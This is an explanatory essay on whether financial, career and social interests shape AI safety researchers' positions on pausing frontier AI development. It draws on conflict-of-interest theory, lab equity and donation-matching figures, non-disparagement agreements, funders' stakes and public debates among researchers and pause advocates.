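# Conflicts of interest in AI safety researchers' positions on pausing AI development

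## What is the dispute, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

AI safety researchers work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them think future systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, but they disagree about whether to call for a halt to building more capable ones. They disagree partly about evidence and strategy, and partly about whether personal interests influence researchers' positions. Many researchers are paid by the companies that a halt would stop, and some advocates of a halt say this is why those researchers oppose one. Some opponents reply that the advocates also have money, status and identity that depend on alarm about AI.

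A pause is a deliberate halt to training AI systems more capable than today's, whether by one company alone, by agreement among several, or under a law. A slowdown, which some writers call pacing, deliberately slows development without halting it. A person can favour a slowdown and oppose a pause, and treating the two as the same causes a lot of confusion about people's positions. The companies at issue are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others.

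The demand for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter, which gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that it was not proposing to ban AI research in general or products already on the market.

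The labs kept training and built up safety teams. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* cites a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, though what qualifies as safety work is undefined. In 2026, calls to slow down also came from inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that a July letter asked for the tools to pace development, not for a pause. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) covered statements made that September.

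Safety researchers who agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about whether to pause development. A researcher who expects disaster might still argue that a pause would restrain only the companies willing to observe it, that safety research needs access to the most capable models, or that nobody could verify compliance. Advocates of a pause answer that the ability to build these systems is advancing faster than the ability to control them, and that safety research lacks time more than anything else.

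### A risk, and not a finding of guilt

People who accuse AI safety researchers of a conflict of interest are using a concept developed in medicine during debates about doctors' ties to drug companies. The usual starting point is *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a short article by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes its definition of the term as "a set of conditions" under which a professional's judgement about a primary interest tends to be "unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is what the professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to get, and the standard example is financial gain.

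The word "conditions" matters most. In a later restatement, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) maintains that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest ever sways anyone. Saying that a researcher has a conflict therefore describes their circumstances and leaves open whether their judgment was affected. Thompson also considers most secondary interests, including money, legitimate until they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

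For a safety researcher who speaks publicly about a pause, the primary interest is judging accurately whether a pause would make people safer. The secondary interests include salary, equity (shares or share options in the employer), promotion and the good opinion of colleagues. Thompson lists professional advancement, personal recognition and favours to friends alongside financial gain, and he explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more. The concept therefore covers more than the accusation usually does, and it applies in the same sense to an advocate whose reputation or funding depends on alarm.

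Thompson measures the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway a judgement and how much harm would follow if it did. Influence is more likely when the gain is large relative to normal income in the profession, or when the relationship with the company is long or close. Severity also depends on how much discretion a person has. A lab technician usually has less room for judgement than the principal investigator, and so less room for bias. By that standard, conflicts of interest are a serious concern on the pause question, because no protocol settles it and a competent, honest person could take either side. Thompson counts accountability to independent reviewers as a safeguard, but it is hard to name anyone who reviews a researcher's public opinions about a pause.

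Critics who make this accusation tend to overlook that a safety researcher may stay at a frontier lab because she believes her work there makes its models less dangerous, and may keep quiet in public so that she can continue it. Thompson distinguishes conflicts of interest from clashes between two primary interests, which he compares to the ordinary dilemmas of medical ethics, where neither value has priority in advance. The researcher's dilemma is partly of the second kind. But keeping quiet also protects her salary, and she may be unable to tell whether the work or the salary decided her choice.

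### Four routes to the same sentence

Accusations in this dispute don't distinguish between lying for gain, motivated reasoning, selection effects, and silence under pressure from an employer. An invented case helps show the differences. Ruth tests models for dangerous behaviour at a frontier lab and owns shares in it. She posts online that a pause would hold back the careful companies and leave the careless ones ahead.

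Ruth may be lying. She may believe that a pause would make everyone safer but write the opposite to protect the value of her shares. Many people take "conflict of interest" to mean this kind of lying, though Thompson's definition does not require it. The lie would also be hard to sustain, because Ruth would have to keep up the pretence among colleagues who know the subject as well as she does.

Ruth may also sincerely believe what she says, partly because she owns the shares. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a welcome conclusion, usually without noticing. For example, she might search an essay in favour of a pause until she finds a weak step, but stop checking an essay against a pause at the first plausible paragraph. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias in scientists can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because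 biased scientists do not know how their behaviour has changed. If Ruth is biased in this way, there is little point in asking her whether the shares influenced her, because she will say no and mean it.

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, make the same point about economists: research involves subjective judgements, so a researcher can tilt results towards a sponsor without being dishonest. They asked economists and members of the American public how far a disclosed conflict lowered their trust in a paper. The size of the author's fee mattered less than they had expected, which they think fits motivated reasoning better than researchers selling results outright. That inference is a little hasty, because the survey measured what readers suspect, and readers can be wrong about how bias works.

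The job may also have changed nothing. Suppose that Ruth came to oppose a pause while she was a student, before any company had offered her anything, and was willing to take the job partly for that reason. A classmate who wanted a pause thought it wrong to work at a frontier lab and joined a nonprofit instead. A poll could then find a wide gap in opinion between the lab and the nonprofit, even though nobody had changed their mind. This is called a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than from what membership did to them.

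Finally, Ruth might support a pause that bound every company. She thinks her sentence is true of a pause by two or three of them. The first draft of her post said so and then called for a treaty, but she thought about how her employer would react and deleted everything after the first sentence. She believes the remaining sentence, but readers take it for opposition. Barrios and colleagues exclude this kind of reticence from their study, noting that fear of publishing controversial results may be an important influence on research but differs in nature from the biases they measure.

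The charge "she opposes a pause because of her equity" fits Ruth if she is lying or has talked herself into that view, but not if she decided as a student. If she cut her post short, the charge misdescribes her, because her judgement is intact but the public never hears it. The charge also leaves out the possibility that she studied the question carefully and would have written the same sentence if she owned no shares.

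A gap between the conclusions of paid and unpaid experts does not show which of these caused it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Dishonest or hopeful authors would produce this difference, but companies could also produce it by paying only for studies of drugs that already looked promising, or by leaving disappointing results unpublished. Any comparison of opinion inside and outside the frontier labs has the same weakness.

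### What a tainted origin does to a claim

Ruth's statement may be true even if her motives are as bad as we can suppose. Concluding that it is false because of where it came from would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a cat on a mat. If the cat is there, the belief that it is there is true, whether the believer looked or took a blow to the head. In his political example, which is closer to this dispute, a politician adopts a position on gun control only because a study found that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive does not make the position wrong, and Klement adds that the position would not be right just because it had cost her campaign money. Similarly, a researcher who gives up a lab salary to campaign for a pause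 has shown sincerity, and perhaps courage, but has not shown that a pause is wise.

Klement also argues that a belief's bad origin is rarely evidence for the opposite view. It would be evidence only if the process behind the belief produced false beliefs more often than true ones, and wishful thinking doesn't. He compares wishful thinking to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right half the time. Ruth's shares give her the same incentive to oppose a pause whether it is a good idea or a bad one.

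A little probability makes this exact. Let H be the claim that a pause would do more harm than good, and S the event that Ruth says so. A listener who updates by Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on H by the ratio

P(S | H) / P(S | not H),

which is the chance that she would say it if it were true, divided by the chance that she would say it if it were false. If she would say it either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A milder bias leaves the ratio above 1 but closer to it, so her word still counts for something; how much is a matter for measurement. To make H less likely than it was before she spoke, Ruth would have to be readier to condemn a pause when a pause is a good idea than when it is a bad one, and greed alone does not have that effect.

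Goldman uses the same kind of ratio to measure how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first expert's opinion. If the second expert is as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the two are. Hiring can also make agreement less informative. If a lab hired only people who already opposed a pause, its hiring would explain why all its staff oppose one. A hundred signatures for or against a pause may therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent opinions would.

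### When the listener has to take someone's word

Conflicts of interest affect how much weight a speaker's word deserves, but some claims don't rest on anyone's word. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony from argument, since a liar's argument can be sound even though the liar's testimony deserves little credit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since become one of the best-known advocates of a halt, argues similarly in *The Genetic Fallacy*, on the site Read the Sequences. He gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Where no such evidence exists, Yudkowsky says, people do need to consider where an idea came from, and to distrust those with untrustworthy motives who can offer only their own authority.

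No experiment has tested what a pause would do. Ruth's sentence looks like an argument, and readers can check some of it themselves, such as whether any company has declared that it would keep going. The rest depends on estimates of how far behind the careless companies are, how much worse the world would be with them in the lead, and what safety researchers could get done in the time gained. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and he presumes that such statements make up a large part of any expert's case. Some of Ruth's estimates may draw on unreleased models that even outside specialists have never seen, and on those points her readers must rely mostly on her judgement.

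Thompson addresses the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors under suspicion ask people to judge their decisions and not their finances. He answers that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to only after the damage is done. This applies fairly well to a pause, but Thompson bases the suspicion of a conflict on past experience of similar cases. Medicine has decades of such experience and AI safety has little, so anyone who appeals to past experience in AI safety is relying partly on cases from other professions.

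Goldman's rule for laypeople is narrower than either camp might like. A layperson who has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the rival is, and no other basis for preferring either is justified in trusting the rival more. There usually is some other basis, such as the quality of the experts' arguments or their past record of being right. Often, too, both experts have something at stake, and then their stakes help the layperson choose only if they differ enough to matter. Goldman is more troubled by bias that a whole research community shares, for example when its members habitually overstate their evidence to protect their funding. Outsiders have a hard time detecting this bias because the researchers they would ask for a second opinion have the same reason to exaggerate.

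## What would a pause cost lab researchers and the people who fund safety work?

Most of the money that lab employees could lose in a pause is in equity, and the best figures are for Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported that the company sold the shares at $83 each, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that in the spring, after funding rounds, Anthropic had valued itself at $965 billion and OpenAI had valued itself at $852 billion.

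Nobody knows how much of that value would survive a pause. If training halted, Anthropic could keep selling its current products and would avoid the cost of building the next ones. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, investors were paying about 22 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expect the company to grow. He also counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which Anthropic might still have to honor during a pause. On his reading of the listing documents, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A pause by Anthropic alone would therefore probably hurt its shares more than one that also stopped its rivals.

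### Pay, shares and the rules for selling them

For early staff, equity is worth far more than salary. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. One outsider estimated in late 2025 that the company was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000.

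Much of the equity takes the form of options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price. At the end of September, holders of Anthropic options could buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, which gave them a paper gain of $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested and $46 billion had not. People who leave generally forfeit unvested equity. Technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, so someone who resigns in protest usually gives up part of a grant. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone.

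Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) divides about $232 billion of options and share awards by 5,300 employees to get an average holding of about $44 million. Few people will hold close to the average. Former staff presumably own some of the awards, and the company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five current staff joined later, when the shares already cost more. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders each hold at least $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees each hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. The Business Times notes that both firms used models and that Reuters could not verify either estimate. Neither estimate separates safety researchers from other staff.

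Anthropic employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day, and can sell up to another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, most of them must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and in many cases 60, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists dates for releasing locked-up shares that run past the results for the second quarter of 2027. These rules exist to prevent insider trading, but they also keep staff financially exposed to a pause, because an employee who expected one the following month could not sell everything first.

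In September, OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that it had filed its paperwork in June and was tentatively aiming to list at the end of the year at the earliest. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a pause just before a listing would deprive them of a long-awaited chance to sell. Google DeepMind's researchers receive shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, which also earns a great deal from advertising, so a pause would probably reduce their wealth by a smaller fraction.

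### The donation match

Anthropic also matches the shares that employees pledge to charity with shares of its own. Employees have publicly said that it matches three to one on up to half of an early employee's equity, and one to one on up to a quarter for later hires. Early staff kept the better terms, though some outsiders once suspected that the company had withdrawn them from everyone. Canelakes found both rates in the plan documents that Anthropic filed for its listing, and reports that about half of the staff take part. Mint puts the dividing line between the two groups at 17 May 2024 and reports that the limits apply to vested shares.

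An early employee with $4 million in vested shares who pledged the maximum would give $2 million and keep $2 million, and Anthropic would add $6 million. Each dollar of her equity would become $2.50 to keep or direct to charity ($1.25 on the later terms), which is why one early employee considered the match part of the pay package. The pledge and match would halve her personal stake in the share price but raise the total that depends on it from $4 million to $10 million. If a pause then halved the share price, she would lose $1 million and her charities would lose $4 million. Without the pledge and match, she would lose $2 million and the charities nothing.

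Some of these pledges are more binding than others. One employee describes his own as legally binding. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, but Canelakes points out that the company's listing documents call those promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The match also costs other shareholders money, as Weinberg discusses in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

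### What one employee's opinion is worth

A large shareholding looks like a strong reason to argue against a pause, until one asks how much a single employee's argument could change. Suppose that Ruth, the invented model tester, holds $4 million of equity, and that a pause would halve its value. She is thinking of calling for one in public. The chance that her stance decides whether the pause happens is 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented too. Her expected loss from speaking out is

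0.5 × $4,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $20.

An executive with $10 billion of equity and a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the matter faces

0.5 × $10,000,000,000 × 1/100 = $50,000,000.

The executive's expected loss is 2.5 million times Ruth's, because the executive has 2,500 times the equity and 1,000 times the influence. The executive's holding is plausible, since Mint puts each founder's stake in Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion at the listing price.

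Changing the numbers for ordinary staff makes little difference. With the average holding of $44 million, Ruth's expected loss would be $220. If she were prominent enough to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the matter, her expected loss on $4 million of equity would be $2,000, which is still small beside her salary. Over the two sessions after Anthropic's first trading day, a $4 million holding would have lost nearly $400,000 as the share price fell.

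The $20 figure is not a reason to expect Ruth to speak, because the same tiny chance shrinks the good she could do by speaking. The calculation also doesn't cover decisions inside the company. A tester whose report can delay a product may have a much larger chance of affecting the share price than Ruth does when she posts online about government policy.

Speaking out can cost a researcher much more in ways that don't depend on whether a pause happens. Suppose half of Ruth's equity has not vested, and speaking out carries a 1 percent chance of losing her job before it does. Her expected loss from that risk alone is $20,000, a thousand times the first figure. Her equity gives her a reason to stay on good terms with her employer, so it would discourage any public criticism of the company, just as it discourages public support for a pause.

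The calculation also assumes that Ruth pursues her own interest deliberately. The $2 million she would lose in a pause may still sway her through motivated reasoning, however unlikely she is to bring one about. She might also dislike thinking that she got rich by doing harm. One Anthropic employee who holds equity has said that its value hardly affects his judgement compared with his social circle, a secure, high-status job and the feeling of being an insider. Another commenter replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. The reply is fair, but the calculation is consistent with the employee's account. Equity gives ordinary staff little strategic reason to oppose a pause, so if it influences them at all, it must do so through their beliefs, their careers or how the people around them see them.

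### Penalties for speaking, and the rest of the job

For a time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. The news site Vox revealed the practice in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. By his account, his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85 percent of his family's net worth, and he was prepared to lose it.

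After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the promises they had signed. It also committed not to cancel vested equity, so Kokotajlo could keep his. The agreements had created a far stronger incentive than Ruth's $20, because a person who refused to sign put all of her vested equity at risk, whether or not what she later said affected policy. The agreements also make it harder to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024.

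Staff who remain at a lab can also risk losing their immigration status. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. This puts pressure on foreign researchers even if they hold no shares.

A pause could also take away work that people enjoy. Michael Dickens, a writer on effective giving who favours delaying advanced AI, points out that many safety researchers trained in machine learning, like doing it, and tend to conclude that more of it is the best way to make AI safe. A pause would stop the part of that work that makes models more capable. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that people who only wanted enjoyable machine-learning work could easily find it elsewhere, and that most of his safety colleagues care a great deal about preventing catastrophe. Researchers could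 still test and study existing models during a pause, and those whose projects need nothing newer might hardly be affected.

Some people also hope to benefit personally from advanced AI. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, is unusually open about this. He has written that whether explosive growth driven by AI comes in 10 years or in 20 might make a big difference to his older relatives' health. A researcher who left a lab and sold all their shares could still have this hope.

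### What staff can do together

Staff who act together have much more than the $20 at stake. If a pause halved the $232 billion that Anthropic's employees hold on paper, they would lose $116 billion between them. A threat of mass resignation that lowered the chance of such a pause by one percentage point would be worth $1.16 billion to them in expectation, or about $219,000 for each of 5,300 employees. One more signature would still add almost nothing to the threat, so an employee who thought only about money could leave the signing to others. But signing carries little risk when everyone else signs, and refusing may be awkward.

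Something like this happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within days. A planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt at the time. The dispute was not about a pause, and many people may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, but any board that considers a pause will remember it.

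If one lab paused alone, its shares would fall and its staff could move to a rival that was still training models. Its executives might anticipate this and reject a pause, even if no employee had threatened to resign or spoken against pausing. The threat of resignations is weaker if a pause binds every lab, because staff would have no rival to join, though they would still lose money.

Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The founders control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and other employees will receive shares that vote only on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees, who have the most money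 at stake, can together overrule the trust. He also reads the documents to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

### Funders whose money is in the labs

Several people who fund safety work outside the labs own part of a lab or are married to someone who does. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky was working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work. He began a post about pausing by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

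Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on making general AI systems more capable and on producing the most useful hardware for training them. He thought such pauses could plausibly last for decades. He was less sure about partial measures, which might drive research to other countries or leave development to the people who worried least. As a compromise, he favoured responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop if its models become dangerous before it has suitable protections.

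Karnofsky also wrote that an American moratorium on training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day would probably be good, even without international enforcement. He had little confidence in that judgement, but such a law would have bound his wife's company, Anthropic. A suspicious reader could more easily dismiss his support for the global pause, on the grounds that it had no prospect of happening, whereas Anthropic had already adopted a responsible scaling policy. He later joined Anthropic and, speaking for himself in an interview, said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice. In less clear cases, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, including whether other companies would follow. That is compatible with his 2023 post, which called some partial pauses harmful.

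Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, invested in Anthropic's first funding round and signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he had declined. He adds that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations more if AI advances faster. Tallinn accepts that criticism of the investment is fair. He worried at the time that investing would signal approval, but he does not think declining would clearly have made the world better. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he did not want to become biased in Anthropic's favour.

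In his last argument, Tallinn treats the shares as a hedge that pays out when AI advances quickly and safety work is urgent. The hedge would pay badly in a pause, when safety researchers would need money to use the extra time. A safety funder with AI shares would then have less to give them, so even a pure altruist in that position has a reason to see a pause as costly. Tallinn signed the letter, which suggests that this reason did not determine his position.

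Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was another early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the amount available for charity presumably still depends on the share price.

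Dickens briefly reviewed some of the organisations that fund safety work. He found financial conflicts at Open Philanthropy, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. His review cannot show how large the ties are or whether they ever changed a grant. Still, a researcher who works outside the labs and owns no shares in them can depend on a funder with a stake in them. Some people complain privately that Open Philanthropy made advocacy harder for groups that feared damaging Anthropic, but these complaints have surfaced only as hearsay.

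### Charities and research groups that expect lab money

The listing could spread this dependence further. Employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and Anthropic's match could add about $53 billion, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Together that is roughly nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Takvim, reports that at least 50 current or former Anthropic employees have promised to give away 10 percent of their income. Some employees have invited charity representatives to the company's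 offices to discuss where to give.

Charities are already preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months removing obstacles to rapid growth, and the director of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, according to KSL. Unlike these groups, AI safety nonprofits have a special reason to take positions on AI policy, and one that calls for a pause may offend prospective donors and help lower the value of their gifts. If the pledges and the match are worth $76 billion, halving the share price would cost charities $38 billion. Much of the money has yet to be transferred, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

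Anthropic also gives money directly. It has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a public benefit fund that it owns. Its board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the valuation rises by half. Canelakes notes that Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The company's leaders keep a say over some of the shares that charities own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

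Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, had a research contract with OpenAI. People often cite Epoch's figures when arguing about how urgent a pause is. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a new model's score on the test, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. None of this shows that Epoch changed a result to please OpenAI. But a search for shareholdings, like the one Dickens made among grantmakers, would not have revealed that OpenAI was Epoch's customer.

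## Does working for a frontier lab turn safety researchers against a pause?

Besides money, a lab job gives a safety researcher status, like-minded colleagues, interesting problems and the hope of making a dangerous company less dangerous. Critics think all of these turn staff against a pause. Holly Elmore makes the accusation most bluntly. She directs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she told people who had joined a lab to make it safer that they were deluded and should quit.

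### Money, prestige and the hope of influence

Elmore argues that one more employee cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has duties to investors and is racing its competitors, and that the company instead changes her too slowly for her to notice. Elmore calls this being "frogboiled", after the story of the frog that stays in water as it heats up. By the time the employee has reason to leave, doing so would mean giving up the money, the prestige and the hope that brought her there. Elmore thinks the damage also reaches people outside the labs, who keep quiet about AI danger because they want a lab to hire them one day, want to cooperate with people who work at one, or trust friends who do.

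In 2016 she favoured trying to get safety-minded people into OpenAI, because AI companies were small and their culture was still forming. She changed her mind after the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were openly racing. Her argument therefore depends on her judgement of how these companies now work, as well as her view of how people respond to money and status.

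Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI strategy, replied to Elmore that his impression of people at the labs did not fit the idea that they are inevitably corrupted, and he asked her how the corruption showed itself. The question was fair, since her post doesn't name anyone who turned against a pause after taking a lab job. But his impression is weak evidence against a change too gradual for the people undergoing it to notice. It is much stronger evidence that lab staff did not knowingly sell out than that they are unbiased.

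Another commenter, Jason, took no position on whether people should work at labs, but drew two more careful hypotheses from Elmore's post. People may underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and they may overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. He suspects that almost everyone thinks they are a net influencer, which cannot be true, because any influence one person exerts is influence someone else receives. This gives a new employee good reason to doubt that she will influence her colleagues more than they influence her. But it does not show that safety staff are influenced more than they influence others, since a few respected researchers could sway many colleagues who have no strong views.

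The commenter calebp listed altruistic reasons for safety researchers to work at a lab. They have more resources there, learn about the newest systems from the people who build them, and may be able to steer the company at a critical moment. They can also influence colleagues and deployment decisions, warn governments if something goes wrong, and donate their pay to charity. He said that these benefits do not necessarily outweigh the costs. A researcher could therefore take the job in good faith, but her judgment could still become biased. If she joined to steer the company, she must later judge whether she still can, when her salary and friendships depend on the answer.

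Jason also asked what would happen if all the staff who shared these concerns left at once. Elmore expected almost nothing to change at the labs, but thought the safety movement outside them would become clearer and more effective. If safety staff have almost no effect on the labs, the harm they do by staying must come mostly from what they and their friends don't say in public, which Elmore does call the real harm.

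Cotton-Barratt accepted that such an effect could exist, but thought it was stronger among people who want jobs in AI policy. He added that lab work can give people more expertise and a better platform. He thought a paper on safety and security that Google DeepMind had just published would have influenced public discussion much less if an unaffiliated group had written it. His reply addresses the charge that labs silence people only for messages that a lab is willing to publish. A call to halt the lab's own training runs is much harder to get approved.

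Elmore and Cotton-Barratt eventually found a disagreement unrelated to anyone's motives. She thinks that countries can coordinate to stop AI development and that technical research will not make advanced AI safe in time. He thinks a halt would need more consensus than is practically achievable without a large change, such as broad agreement among scientists, public alarm about how AI is altering daily life, or better tools for coordination. She pointed to treaties against the spread of weapons. He answered that AI's huge economic value would make a pause harder to achieve than any of those treaties.

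In a 2026 episode of Shapira's podcast, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore recalled calling the researcher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic. She said that people with equity in Anthropic or OpenAI partly hope their company will win, and that technical safety researchers either work for the companies or depend on them for permission to examine their models. The point about access is her best evidence that labs have leverage over outsiders, because anyone can check that arrangement. Some companies publish their models in full, so outsiders can study those without asking, but a researcher who needs a lab's unreleased model has a practical reason not to antagonise the lab.

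### Careers and sincere concern

Michael Dickens asks whether researchers who oppose a pause do so for ethical reasons or because a pause would interfere with their careers. He distinguishes people who only pretend to care about catastrophe, people who care but rationalise choices they made for other reasons, and people who care and make honest mistakes. He says outsiders struggle to tell these groups apart, and people who rationalise may not be able to tell that they are doing it.

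Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who answered him, runs a team that tries to work out why AI models do what they do, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nanda said that many of his colleagues entered the field because arguments about AI risk had convinced them, that they complain when a project drifts away from those risks, and that some give up credit for work they think matters. He said he would be "completely shocked" if half the people he had in mind were not strongly motivated to prevent a catastrophe. He also conceded that the conflicts of interest seem real, and he thought it more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders.

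Nanda observes these people at work, so his testimony is decent evidence that few of them are pretending. But it doesn't help distinguish honest mistakes from rationalisation, and sincere concern may even make rationalisation more likely. A researcher who cares a great deal about catastrophe needs to believe that her work helps if she is to take the salary with an easy conscience. A pause is awkward for her because its advocates say the company she helps is the problem.

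Enjoyable machine-learning work is available elsewhere, as Nanda pointed out, but fewer employers combine it with high pay, high status and the belief that one is protecting humanity. 80,000 Hours opened its interview with Nanda with a remark about not being able to imagine a career other than working at the forefront of AI and helping it go better. The remark combines ambition with a moral aim, and a pause would separate the two because the forefront would stop advancing.

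Nanda has also given reasons for not campaigning for a ban. In 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who want an international ban on building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), called on lab employees who privately agreed with them to say so publicly. Nanda replied that a ban might be nice in theory but was not remotely politically feasible, and that governments would probably implement it badly. He thought other policies would achieve more because they were more likely to happen, and he did not believe that alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) was so hard that every current plan was doomed. He told readers they could hold his refusal against him, but asked them to remember that disagreement was also a plausible explanation for it.

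These reasons are a better answer to the charge of bias than any assurance about motives, because readers can assess some of them without trusting Nanda. Working at Google DeepMind gives him no special knowledge of what governments will agree to. Elmore told Shapira that 60 to 80 percent of the public supports her group's positions, depending on the question. That is relevant to what governments will agree to, though people can approve of a pause in a survey and still not want to accept its downsides. Nanda's view of how hard alignment is depends much more on expert judgement, and bias could affect that judgement without showing in his argument.

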